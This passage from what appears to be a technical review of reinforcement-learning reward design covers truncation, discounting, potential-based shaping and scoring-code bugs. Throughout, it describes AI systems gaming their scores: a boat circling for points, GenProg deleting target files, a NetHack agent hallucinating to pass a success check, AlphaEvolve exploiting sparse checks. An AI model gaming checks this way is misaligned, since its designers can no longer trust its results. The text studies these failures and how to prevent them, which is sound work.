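Another option is to let some episodes run longer. If no reward is larger than R, rewards more than n steps after the nominal limit can change the return at that limit by at most Rγⁿ/(1 − γ). *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to decide how far to extend the episodes used for the first training of its value estimates. With rewards of at most 1, bringing the possible error below 1 point takes 459 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999. Over 15 simulated robot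 tasks, the extension reduced the number of steps needed by 10.4%.

### Termination and truncation in learning code

For years, most learning programs marked the end of an episode with a single "done" flag, which did not distinguish a fall from a time limit. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found that counting the reward expected after a time limit clearly improved simulated walking, especially for the two robots that reached the limit most often. They noted that researchers often overlooked this choice or left it undocumented.

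Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, now returns separate flags for termination and truncation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field and writes that most code from before 2022 ignores it. Rawat also writes that ignoring it reduces performance by 20–40% on standard robot benchmarks and attributes this figure to Pardo et al., but their paper presents learning curves and doesn't state such a range.

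Recent specialist work mostly distinguishes termination from truncation correctly. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes carrying value past time limits as standard practice. The software library *rl-triton* (2026) separates termination, truncation, and the edge of a batch of data, where the recording stops but the episode continues.

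Mistakes still get through, partly because they are hard to notice. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately corrupted the data passing between a simulator and a learning program. In one test, on a simulated pendulum, they reported time limits as terminations once, 1% of the time or every time, with three random seeds for each. They checked the learning curve for sufficient improvement and for a final return within the normal range, but neither check caught any of the nine runs. Counting episodes and adding up their rewards also failed, because the false flag changes neither total. Comparing step-by-step records kept by the simulator and the learning program caught all nine, and on this task the record-keeping added a median of 3% to training time.

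However, the same experiments suggest that the damage is often small. Across four simulated tasks and every kind of fault that Gou and Lu introduced between the simulator and the learning program, 723 of the 728 runs that passed both learning-curve checks produced policies that scored about as well as normal ones. For the pendulum, one likely reason is that every episode lasts equally long, so a false ending cannot make one policy's episodes shorter than another's. A false ending is much more harmful when the agent can cause it. When Pronovost and colleagues marked emergency stops as terminations, their lunar lander learned to avoid the stops. Gou and Lu also caution that their tasks gave frequent rewards and that the damage may be greater on harder tasks.

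Besides correct flags, the program needs the last state of the episode so that it can estimate that state's value. Many simulators reset as soon as an episode ends. Gou and Lu list a reported bug in the SuperSuit library in which data from the reset overwrote the final observation.

Programmers also make the opposite mistake of carrying value past a true ending. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the most common one-line error in computing returns. In the corridor, the target for falling into the pit would include estimated rewards from steps that never happen. The book gives a short test of whether the target at each terminal step equals the reward alone. The test is useful, but it would also pass a program that labelled every time limit as terminal.

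A similar confusion can distort the evaluation of finished policies. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a "truncation bias" in judging robots from recorded attempts. If the evaluator counts a robot that ran out of time as one that would never have succeeded, it will underrate slow but competent policies.

In language-model training, the time limit is usually a maximum answer length, counted in tokens, or fragments of words. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a model learning a puzzle task with a limit of 256 tokens. Every answer ran over the limit and so failed the check, and the identical scores gave the model nothing to learn from. The limit was too short, but the flat reward had looked like a fault in the scoring or the algorithm. By the third version, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3%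 of answers ran over and the average reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

### The measuring window

A fitness function also has a time limit, even when no learning program estimates a value. It measures behaviour between a start time and an end time, and the choice of those times is part of the goal.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with bodies and control systems that evolved together. Lehman and colleagues recount that in his first attempt to evolve walking, fitness was the average ground speed during a life of ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over instead of evolving legs, and some somersaulted as they fell to travel further.

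When creatures are scored on average speed, a short time limit can favour falling over walking. A creature that travels 5 metres by falling averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds, which is enough to outscore any slower walker. Over 100 seconds, the same fall averages only 0.05 metres per second. A longer window therefore makes falling less effective, but taller creatures fall further, so evolution could offset part of the loss by increasing height.

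Sims first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped falling, and then began scoring, so a tall creature collapsed before its movement counted. For swimming, he gave more weight to speed in the last part of the test, so that a single push at the start counted for less than steady movement.

The falling creatures start the scoring window with height they did nothing to gain, and the diving hopper ends it with a fall that doesn't lower its score. Neither trick would help if the score also covered the time outside the window, when something has to lift the creatures up or get the hopper back on its foot.

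Lehman and colleagues also describe a related problem that Peter Krcah later encountered with jumping creatures. His first fitness function, the greatest height of the centre of gravity, sometimes favoured tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures on how high they raised the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures evolved into a long pole with a heavy head, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The function kept measuring the same block even when it was no longer the lowest, so the score improved almost tenfold without a jump.

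### The discount factor as part of the goal

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, whereas a cut-off ignores all rewards after a certain point. Designers often choose the discount factor γ to make learning stable, but it also determines which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent can take 1 point on its next step, or work for fifty steps and receive 10 points on the last. The later reward contributes 10γ⁴⁹ to the return. At γ = 0.95 this is about 0.81, so the agent should take the single point. At γ = 0.99 it is about 6.1, so the agent should work for the 10 points. The preference switches at about γ = 0.954. If the owner would rather have the 10 points, a goal function with γ = 0.95 is wrong, however well the agent learns.

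Discounting can also change the agent's best choice in the corridor. With c = 1.5 and no discount, walking to the goal returns −2 and walking into the pit returns −4. At γ = 0.85, the returns are −4.07 and −3.63, because the 10 points at the goal, eight steps away, are discounted to 3.2. The agent now does better by walking into the pit, even though the rewards are unchanged.

How fast the discount factor γ reduces the weight of rewards in simulated time depends on how often the agent acts. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses nearly two thirds of its weight over 100 steps, which for the hopper is less than a second. If a programmer halves the time between actions and leaves γ unchanged, rewards lose weight twice as fast in simulated time. To keep the original discounting per second, the programmer would need to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995.

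A short horizon doesn't always produce short-lived behaviour. Rewards more than a few seconds ahead could hardly have influenced the hopper that kept going for two hours, but staying upright for the next second also allows it to continue after that. Discounting causes more problems when a good outcome requires an early sacrifice, as in the choice between 1 point and 10.

### No discount and no time limit

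Setting γ = 1 would remove this preference for early rewards. This works when every episode has a fixed maximum length, and in the original corridor, where delay always lowers the return. Without a time limit, though, the return may be infinite. An agent that earns 1 point per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite return, so the goal function cannot rank them.

The learning program has the same problem. In a loop that gives 1 point per step, the update at γ = 1 sets each state's value to 1 plus the value of the next state. No finite values satisfy this equation, and the estimates keep rising for as long as training continues.

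There may be no best policy even when every return is finite. In one example, a pot grows by 1 point per step, and the agent can end the episode at any step by taking it. At γ = 0.95, the discounted return is highest if the agent takes the pot at step 19 or 20. At γ = 0.99, it is highest at step 99 or 100. At γ = 1, waiting one more step always gives a higher return than taking the pot now, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

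The designer can avoid infinite totals by scoring the average reward per step, as with the can-collecting robot. But the long-run average ignores anything that happens only for a limited time, so a robot that wastes its first thousand steps gets the same score as one that starts work immediately.

A time limit keeps the undiscounted return finite, but learning can still fail if the agent can't observe how much time remains. When Pardo and colleagues trained such agents at γ = 1, the value estimates had to average over very different amounts of remaining reward, and performance often collapsed. One hopper learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

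## Bonuses for progress and the loops they create

The bonus for staying upright, which the motionless hopper collected, is useful early in training because a robot that keeps falling over gets little practice at hopping. Researchers call an extra reward for apparent progress a shaping reward, and designers add one because an agent that explores at random rarely finds a distant goal. From cell 2 of the corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random reaches the goal before the pit one time in five. If the goal were at cell 1,000, the agent would reach it one time in 500, and the other 499 episodes would give it no evidence that a goal existed.

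The idea of rewarding progress comes from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a dog that learns to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards it for entering the closet, later for approaching the slippers, and later still for picking them up. A trainer can stop rewarding a step once the dog has mastered it, but a hand-written reward function usually keeps applying the same rule, so an agent can collect the reward for an early step as often as it can repeat that step.

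### Pacing in the corridor

Suppose each step in the corridor carries a penalty of c = 0.25 and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 1, with no extra penalty for stepping back. Walking straight to the goal gives a return of 10 − 2 + 8 = 16. But one step back and one step forward together earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and leave the agent where it was. If the task ends after 100 steps, the best plan is to pace back and forth 46 times and enter the goal on the last step, for a return of 16 + 23 = 39. An agent that never enters the goal gets at most 28.

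Raising the reward for the goal does not help, since the agent can still collect all of it on the last step. Without a time limit, the agent has no reason to finish.

Discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards, but it stops the pacing only if γ is fairly low. An agent in cell 9 gets an immediate reward of 10.75 for entering the goal. Pacing forever from the same cell has a discounted return of (0.75γ − 0.25)/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 10.75 when γ is above about 0.977. At γ = 0.99, the return from pacing is about 24.7.

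### The boat, the bicycle and the football robot

The boat-racing agent on Krakovna's list found a loop like this in the video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not directly by progressing around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, hitting them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Circling earned more points than was possible by completing the course normally, so better training would not have made the agent race.

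In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Their explanation, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), was that they rewarded riding towards the goal and did not punish riding away from it. The agent therefore earned bonuses on one half of each circle and received no penalty on the other. Parr instead suggests in a set of slides that a bonus for balancing can cause such circling.

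Parr also describes a football robot that received a bonus for getting the ball. It learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tried to score. Few details of this case are available, but a simulated football team from the same period shows one way to prevent the problem. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) rated their evolving teams on a list of achievements, from getting near the ball and kicking it up to scoring goals and winning. They weighted the achievements so that each counted for more than all the lesser ones combined. Kicking the ball could improve a player's score by at most about a hundredth of a point, while a win was worth 30 points more than a loss. The team finished mid-table at the 1998 RoboCup, with a win, a loss and a draw.

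This works because every minor bonus has a maximum for the whole match, whereas a bonus the agent receives at each step has none unless the program keeps count.

### Potential-based shaping

In the corridor, charging the agent 1 point for each step back would stop the pacing, because it would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way forward. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that indicates how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the agent then receives the bonus

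F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that a policy is best with these bonuses exactly when it is best without them. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had proved a similar result in 1975.

To see why it holds, add up the discounted bonuses over n steps, as the agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, which leaves

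γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The bonuses then change the return by exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent takes. Policies therefore keep their ranking, and a nearly best policy stays nearly best.

Klassen gives another proof, which works one action at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

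Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is the same equation for Q − Φ, with R + F in place of R. The equation has only one solution, so the shaped action values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a state, so the best action stays best.

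Without discounting, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero. With discounting, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s yields (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is slightly positive if the potential is negative. The agent still gains nothing overall. The remaining bonuses from s onwards are worth −Φ(s), and going round the loop first delays them by L steps, which reduces their value by exactly the amount the loop added.

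### Assumptions and necessity

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. If γ = 1, it also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state that gives no further reward. The γ in the bonus has to match the γ in the return, although Parr notes that people sometimes leave it out of the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus on states and actions without this form, there is some environment and original reward for which the bonus changes the best policy. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use another form safely. In the corridor with c = 0.6, for example, the one-sided bonus does no harm, because a step back and a step forward incur a total penalty of 1.2 and a bonus of only 1. But the designer has to check this again whenever the step penalty changes, while a potential-based bonus needs no such check.

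### The potential of the last state

Most simulated tasks end, which leaves the discounted potential of the final state, γⁿΦ(sₙ), in the return. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this term can reverse an agent's preferences, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. In his example, an agent chooses between two exits with rewards of 0 and 100. The first exit has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With the bonuses, the first exit yields 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

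The corridor shows the same effect with a more natural potential, the cell number. With c = 2 and no discount, walking from cell 2 to the goal returned −6, and walking to the pit returned −5. The bonuses add 10 − 2 = 8 to the goal's return and 0 − 2 = −2 to the pit's. The returns are now 2 and −7, so the best policy from cell 2 is to walk to the goal.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The step from cell 9 into the goal then has a bonus of −9, and the bonuses add up to −2 on either route. The total return is −8 for the route to the goal and −7 for the route to the pit, one point apart as before.

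Treating the end as an absorbing state explains why this works. If the simulation continued, the step from the last state into an absorbing state with potential zero would add −Φ(sₙ) to the agent's reward, cancelling the extra term. Most programs stop before that step, so the agent keeps the bonus.

The repair also works for the constants discussed earlier. Adding k to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential −k/(1 − γ). Setting the final potential to zero makes the last bonus k/(1 − γ), which equals the usual k plus the discounted lump sum that compensates for the time after the episode ends.

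Most designers would probably prefer the reversed ranking in the corridor, since they want the agent to reach the goal, but they should get it by raising the reward for the goal. Otherwise the right behaviour depends on the size of a bonus that was only meant to speed up learning, and someone who later halves or removes the bonus may make the agent walk into the pit again.

Some simpler repairs are not enough. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no bonus on the last step. In the corridor, the bonuses would then total 7 on the way to the goal and −1 on the way to the pit, which still favours the goal by 8. Giving all endings the same nonzero potential works only without discounting, because with discounting a positive final potential favours early endings and a negative one favours late endings.

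When several agents learn together, a nonzero final potential can make them settle on a bad outcome. Grześ describes a game in which two agents move twice and can end up with 10, 9 or −10 points. They would not normally stay with a plan that leads to −10, because one of them could do better by changing its first move. A large enough potential on the −10 ending removes that agent's incentive to change.

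### Potentials at a time limit

Grześ recommends a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This is right when the limit is part of the task. When the program carries value past a training limit, the last state should keep its ordinary potential. With shaped rewards, the program's estimate for that state is V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ), so the potential cancels:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) + γⁿ[V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ)] = γⁿV(sₙ)

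Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) follow this rule in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They set the potential to zero at true endings and use the ordinary potential at the time limit.

Mixing the two treatments can make the agent walk into the pit again. Suppose the earlier corridor has c = 1 and a five-step training limit, and the potential is the cell number, with zero at the pit and the goal. An agent walking towards the goal stops in cell 7, having lost 5 points for its steps and gained 5 in bonuses. The shaped value of cell 7 is 7 − 7 = 0, so the walk totals 0. Walking into the pit totals −3 − 2 = −5, and the difference of 5 is the same as without bonuses. If the program wrongly sets the potential of cell 7 to zero at the cut-off, the bonuses add up to −2 instead of 5. The walk towards the goal then totals −7, which is worse than the −5 for walking into the pit.

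### Whether the agent learns the best policy

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still help or hinder learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, adding the bonuses has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential. A potential close to the true values therefore speeds up learning. If it equals the true value of every state under the best policy, the shaped values are all zero and the agent has little left to learn. Klassen describes how Ng and his co-authors approximated such a potential in a gridworld where a move succeeds 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the remaining steps, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

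Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested good and bad guesses in nine-by-nine gridworlds, where the agent sees only the area around it and must find the single opening in a wall or a line of lava. They ran 160 training runs, ten for each combination of settings. With lava, a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal made learning faster than no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no clear benefit.

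The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. It is negative everywhere except at the goal and is set to zero when an episode ends, so dying earns a bonus. Halfway along the route, a step into lava earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. An agent that reaches the goal collects the same total bonus, but an untrained agent seldom gets that far. Adding 1 to every potential except the final zero would turn the bonus for dying into a deduction, but reaching the goal would then incur a deduction too.

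For comparison, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a one-sided bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. Moving back and forth between two cells forever would earn about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while the reward for the task is at most 1. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task. In a world with no lava and the smaller of two fields of view, some agents with the shortest-path potential also got stuck in loops and never learned. The cause remains unclear. Negative potentials give a small reward for standing still, which seemed a likely cause, but the loops persisted when the researchers shifted the potential to remove that reward.

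*RECREG* (2026), a study of safe learning, found a similar problem. In one of its gridworld tests, potential-based shaping made the agent settle on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

Some researchers deliberately break the zero rule. If only the goal gives a reward and the final potential is zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, no matter how close the agent came. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) keep the nonzero potential at the end so that near misses score higher. One learner trains on these biased rewards and chooses the actions. Another learns from the same experience with the original rewards, and its policy is the one they keep, so the bias affects only where the agent explores. Cipollone and colleagues prove that this policy converges to the optimal one, provided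 the algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose.

### Recent practice

Designers have often based the potential on distance to the goal, but that distance is hard to define for tasks such as tidying a room. Some recent systems get the potential from a model instead. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images, and *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model's measure of progress through the task. If the model gives a wrong potential, learning may slow, but the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The guarantee also covers potentials that change during training, so the model's estimates can be updated. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), which compares twelve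 families of methods, treats as unresolved how fast the bonuses can change before learning becomes unstable.

The same rule now appears in work on language-model agents doing multi-step tasks. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lets the potential depend on everything that has happened so far, and requires matching discounts and a final potential of zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result.

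*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that the guarantee disappears when a language model writes the whole reward freely. People also write bonuses by hand, and Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of 19 papers on autonomous driving. A bonus that the agent can earn only once cannot accumulate over a long episode, but it may still change which policy is best.

*What Broke & Why* describes the problem in web tasks, where a model that earns points just for filling in a field learns to do so repeatedly and never submits the form. The guide recommends rewarding intermediate steps only if the model completes the task. The model then gains nothing by never finishing, but it can still gain by delaying. In the corridor with the one-sided bonus, the best plan already enters the goal on step 100, so it would meet this condition and still return 39. Giving the bonus only for the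 first visit to each cell would make the direct walk best again, because every extra step would reduce the return by 0.25.

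## Failures in scoring code and physics engines

In the corridor, the program always calculates the return correctly, even when the best policy is to walk into the pit. In other tasks, the calculation itself can fail because the program has nothing to measure, the result is too large to store, or the simulated physics behind the measurement is wrong. The program usually still produces a number, and a search for high scores tends to end up wherever that number is best.

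### Empty and missing input

GenProg evolves patches for faulty software and scores each patch by the number of tests it passes. It "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. A test for sorted order typically checks for a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and an empty list passes because it has no pairs. Logicians call such a result vacuously true, and formal specifications can fail in the same way.

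Rejecting empty lists would not be enough, because a list with one item has no pairs to compare either, and a list that repeats the same item has no pairs in the wrong order. A proper test also has to check that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write sorting tests with human programmers in mind, and a human programmer would be unlikely to discard the data.

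In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target text stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their programs were broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. Code that sums the differences across whatever files it finds would do this, because the total is zero when there are no files.

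Deleting the target file gave every candidate a perfect score, including those that had done nothing unusual, so the score could no longer separate good programs from bad ones. Treating a missing file as an error would prevent the false scores, but a single candidate could then halt the whole search. Storing the targets where candidates cannot change or delete them is safer.

In a 1997 student tournament at UT Austin, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved neural network won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Counting a missing reply as a loss let a player win by crashing its opponent, though the rule is reasonable when an opponent is merely slow.

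### Overflow and singular values

In 1997, Feldt evolved software to control the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that catches a landing plane. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

Whole numbers roll over when they exceed the largest value their storage can hold. In 16 bits, for example, a program can store the values 0 to 65,535, so it records a force of 65,536 units as 0 and a force of 65,546 units as 10. Because the fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, an enormous force could score better than any real braking force.

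A check that rejected forces beyond what the cable could bear would have caught this. Comparing the force with the plane's motion would also have caught it, since the average braking force multiplied by the stopping time must equal the momentum the plane loses. A plane that stops under zero force fails that comparison regardless of what caused the zero.

The search for low-energy carbon structures broke down at zero distance between atoms. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at distance r, shows how an otherwise good model can fail there:

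E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. At ordinary distances the repulsion keeps the atoms apart. As r approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. A simulation that starts with separate atoms rarely pushes them past the repulsion, but an evolutionary search can place them anywhere, including close enough for the attraction to dominate.

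The physicists patched their model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same point. The next search found low-energy structures that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A broader fix would have rejected every arrangement with distances outside the range they had tested the model on.

Outright rejection can make the search harder, though. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes experiments with AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs to raise a score. In one problem, the score could have been the number of cylinders that touch each other, with minus infinity for any illegal arrangement. A score that varied continuously with the distances worked better and faster. A designer can search with a score like this and still apply the strict rule before accepting the final answer.

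Rounding errors can also make an invalid answer look valid. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) guards against this with a separate check after the optimisation. The check rounds the solution to exact fractions, recalculates everything without rounding, and replaces each logarithm with a fraction chosen so that any error makes the check stricter.

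### Division by zero, logarithms and not-a-number values

A score that is a ratio can reward the wrong behaviour well before anything overflows. Suppose a designer wants an efficient walking robot and scores it on distance divided by energy. A robot that walks 1 metre on 10 joules scores 0.1. One that twitches forward by 1 millimetre on 0.001 joules scores 1, ten times as much. If the designer adds 1 joule to the energy before dividing, the walker scores about 0.09 and the twitcher about 0.001.

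| Formula | Boundary value | Resulting behaviour | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance ÷ energy | energy near zero | The robot barely moves | Add a fixed amount to the energy |
| total ÷ number of items | no items | The agent produces nothing and gets a default score or an error | Give the empty case an explicit failing score |
| log p | p near zero | One rare event outweighs the rest of the episode | Set a minimum for p |
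| (value − mean) ÷ spread | nearly equal values | Random noise causes large learning updates | Set a minimum for the spread |
| reject if error > limit | error is not a number | The program accepts a broken candidate | Accept only if error ≤ limit |

Programmers may set a minimum on the argument of a logarithm to avoid numerical errors, but this also changes the goal function. For instance, the imitation reward −log(1 − D) grows without limit as the discriminator's estimate D approaches 1. If 1 − D cannot fall below 10⁻⁸, the reward cannot exceed about 18.4. Raising the minimum to 10⁻⁴ lowers the cap to about 9.2, which halves the reward for a perfect imitation.

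The last row of the table involves NaN ("not a number"), which floating-point arithmetic returns for operations such as 0/0. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that rejects errors above a limit lets NaN through. Accepting only errors at or below the limit keeps NaN out and gives the same result for ordinary numbers. Sorting can also let NaN through. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sorts NaN values to the end of a list, so a program that sorts its scores in ascending order and keeps the last ten will keep candidates whose score is NaN.

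During training, one NaN reward can spread to all the weights of a neural network and make every output NaN, which is easy to notice. Division by a very small spread is more likely to be mistaken for ordinary unstable learning. *Horizon Imagination* (2026), which trains agents inside a learned simulator, avoids very small divisors by dividing by the measured scale or by 1, whichever is larger.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

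Caps also protect a learning program from extreme values, but they can change what the agent should do. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN program learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. Points in these games vary greatly in size, so DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues examined how clipping affected play.

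In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, or 64 times as much. After reward clipping, each is worth 1. The agent trained on the clipped rewards maximised how often it scored, regardless of the number of points, so it had no reason to prefer ghosts and did not prefer them.

Dividing all the rewards by 1,600 would have preserved the ranking of policies, but in games with small rewards the learning signal would then have been tiny. Van Hasselt and colleagues instead proposed Pop-Art, which rescales the learning targets separately for each game. The program keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of the targets y, and trains a network to predict (y − μ)/σ. Whenever these statistics change to μ′ and σ′, the program adjusts the weights w and offset b of the network's last layer:

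w′ = (σ/σ′)w
b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

This leaves every prediction in the original units unchanged. The goal function also stays the same, because the program rescales only the quantities it uses for learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues also suggest a minimum for σ², in case rounding errors make it zero or negative.

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of the learning updates varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 57 games, so no single step size could suit them all. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games, although the median improvement was only 0.4%.

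In some games, agents did worse when they learned from the true rewards. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot a mothership, which earned many points and advanced the agent to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to considering rewards within about a dozen seconds. Clipping accidentally compensated for this short horizon by shrinking the mothership's large reward.

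*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) later trained a single agent on all 57 games. Without reward clipping, its median score was 101% of the human level, while an agent without Pop-Art stayed close to 0%. With clipping, the Pop-Art agent reached 110% and the other about 60%. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping still helped because many Atari games happen to favour collecting as many rewards as possible, regardless of size.

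A more recent alternative compresses large values instead of cutting them off. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the agent DreamerV3, uses the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

where sign(x) is 1 for positive and −1 for negative numbers. It turns 25 into about 3.3 and 1,600 into about 7.4, and unlike a plain logarithm it also works for zero and negative numbers. The network predicts the compressed values, and the program converts them back before using them, so a ghost is still worth 64 pellets. If a designer compressed the rewards and never converted them back, a ghost would be worth little more than two.

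These methods do not always help when rewards are very small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards of a simple game called Catch by 0.001, 1 and 1,000. At 1,000, an agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996 and the same kind of agent without it scored 0.002. At 0.001, neither did better than random play. The rule in *Horizon Imagination* can shrink large values but cannot enlarge small ones, because it always divides by at least 1.

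### Measures that miss part of the behaviour

A measure can also be calculated correctly but omit the behaviour that matters. One GenProg experiment limited the processor time a candidate could use, to stop runaway programs. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, and these never reached the limit because a sleeping program performs no computation. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

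*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection of evolution anecdotes, describes an agent that had to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent reached an unprecedented success rate of 40% without ever leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold there, which causes hallucinations that change the appearance of every monster at every step. The success check used only the symbol on the screen, so the agent passed if a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, which often happened eventually. Earlier learning methods had not found this loophole, but that was little evidence that the check was sound.

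Checking a mathematical condition at a few points is easier than checking it everywhere. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve exploited checks made only at selected points, such as a test for positive values. For example, suppose a function has to be positive between 0 and 1, and the scoring program tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every tested point, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. The program can prevent this by using a limit L on how steep the function can be. If the points are a distance d apart and every tested value exceeds Ld/2, the function cannot reach zero between them. In this example Ld/2 is about 3.1, so the program would reject the function.

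*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) had a similar problem with a quantity that should fall as a mathematical procedure advances. Some early candidates for this quantity relied on the number of objects the procedure had created. That number tracks how long the procedure has run, so it can produce a steady trend without measuring progress.

### How physics engines create free energy

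A physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates motion and collisions, divides time into short steps and approximates what happens within each one. The approximation can add energy that no muscle or motor supplied, and an agent scored on speed or height can use this energy.

Karl Sims's virtual creatures did so when he tried to evolve swimming. Some of them shot through the water at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats velocity v and acceleration a as constant during each step of length h:

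new position = x + hv
new velocity = v + ha

For example, the pull of a spring changes as the weight on it moves, but the method keeps using the pull from the start of the step, so the weight overshoots. If the weight should swing at ω radians per second, each step of h seconds multiplies its energy by exactly 1 + ω²h². With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that should swing once per second gains about 4% in energy every second. One that should swing ten times per second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it started with.

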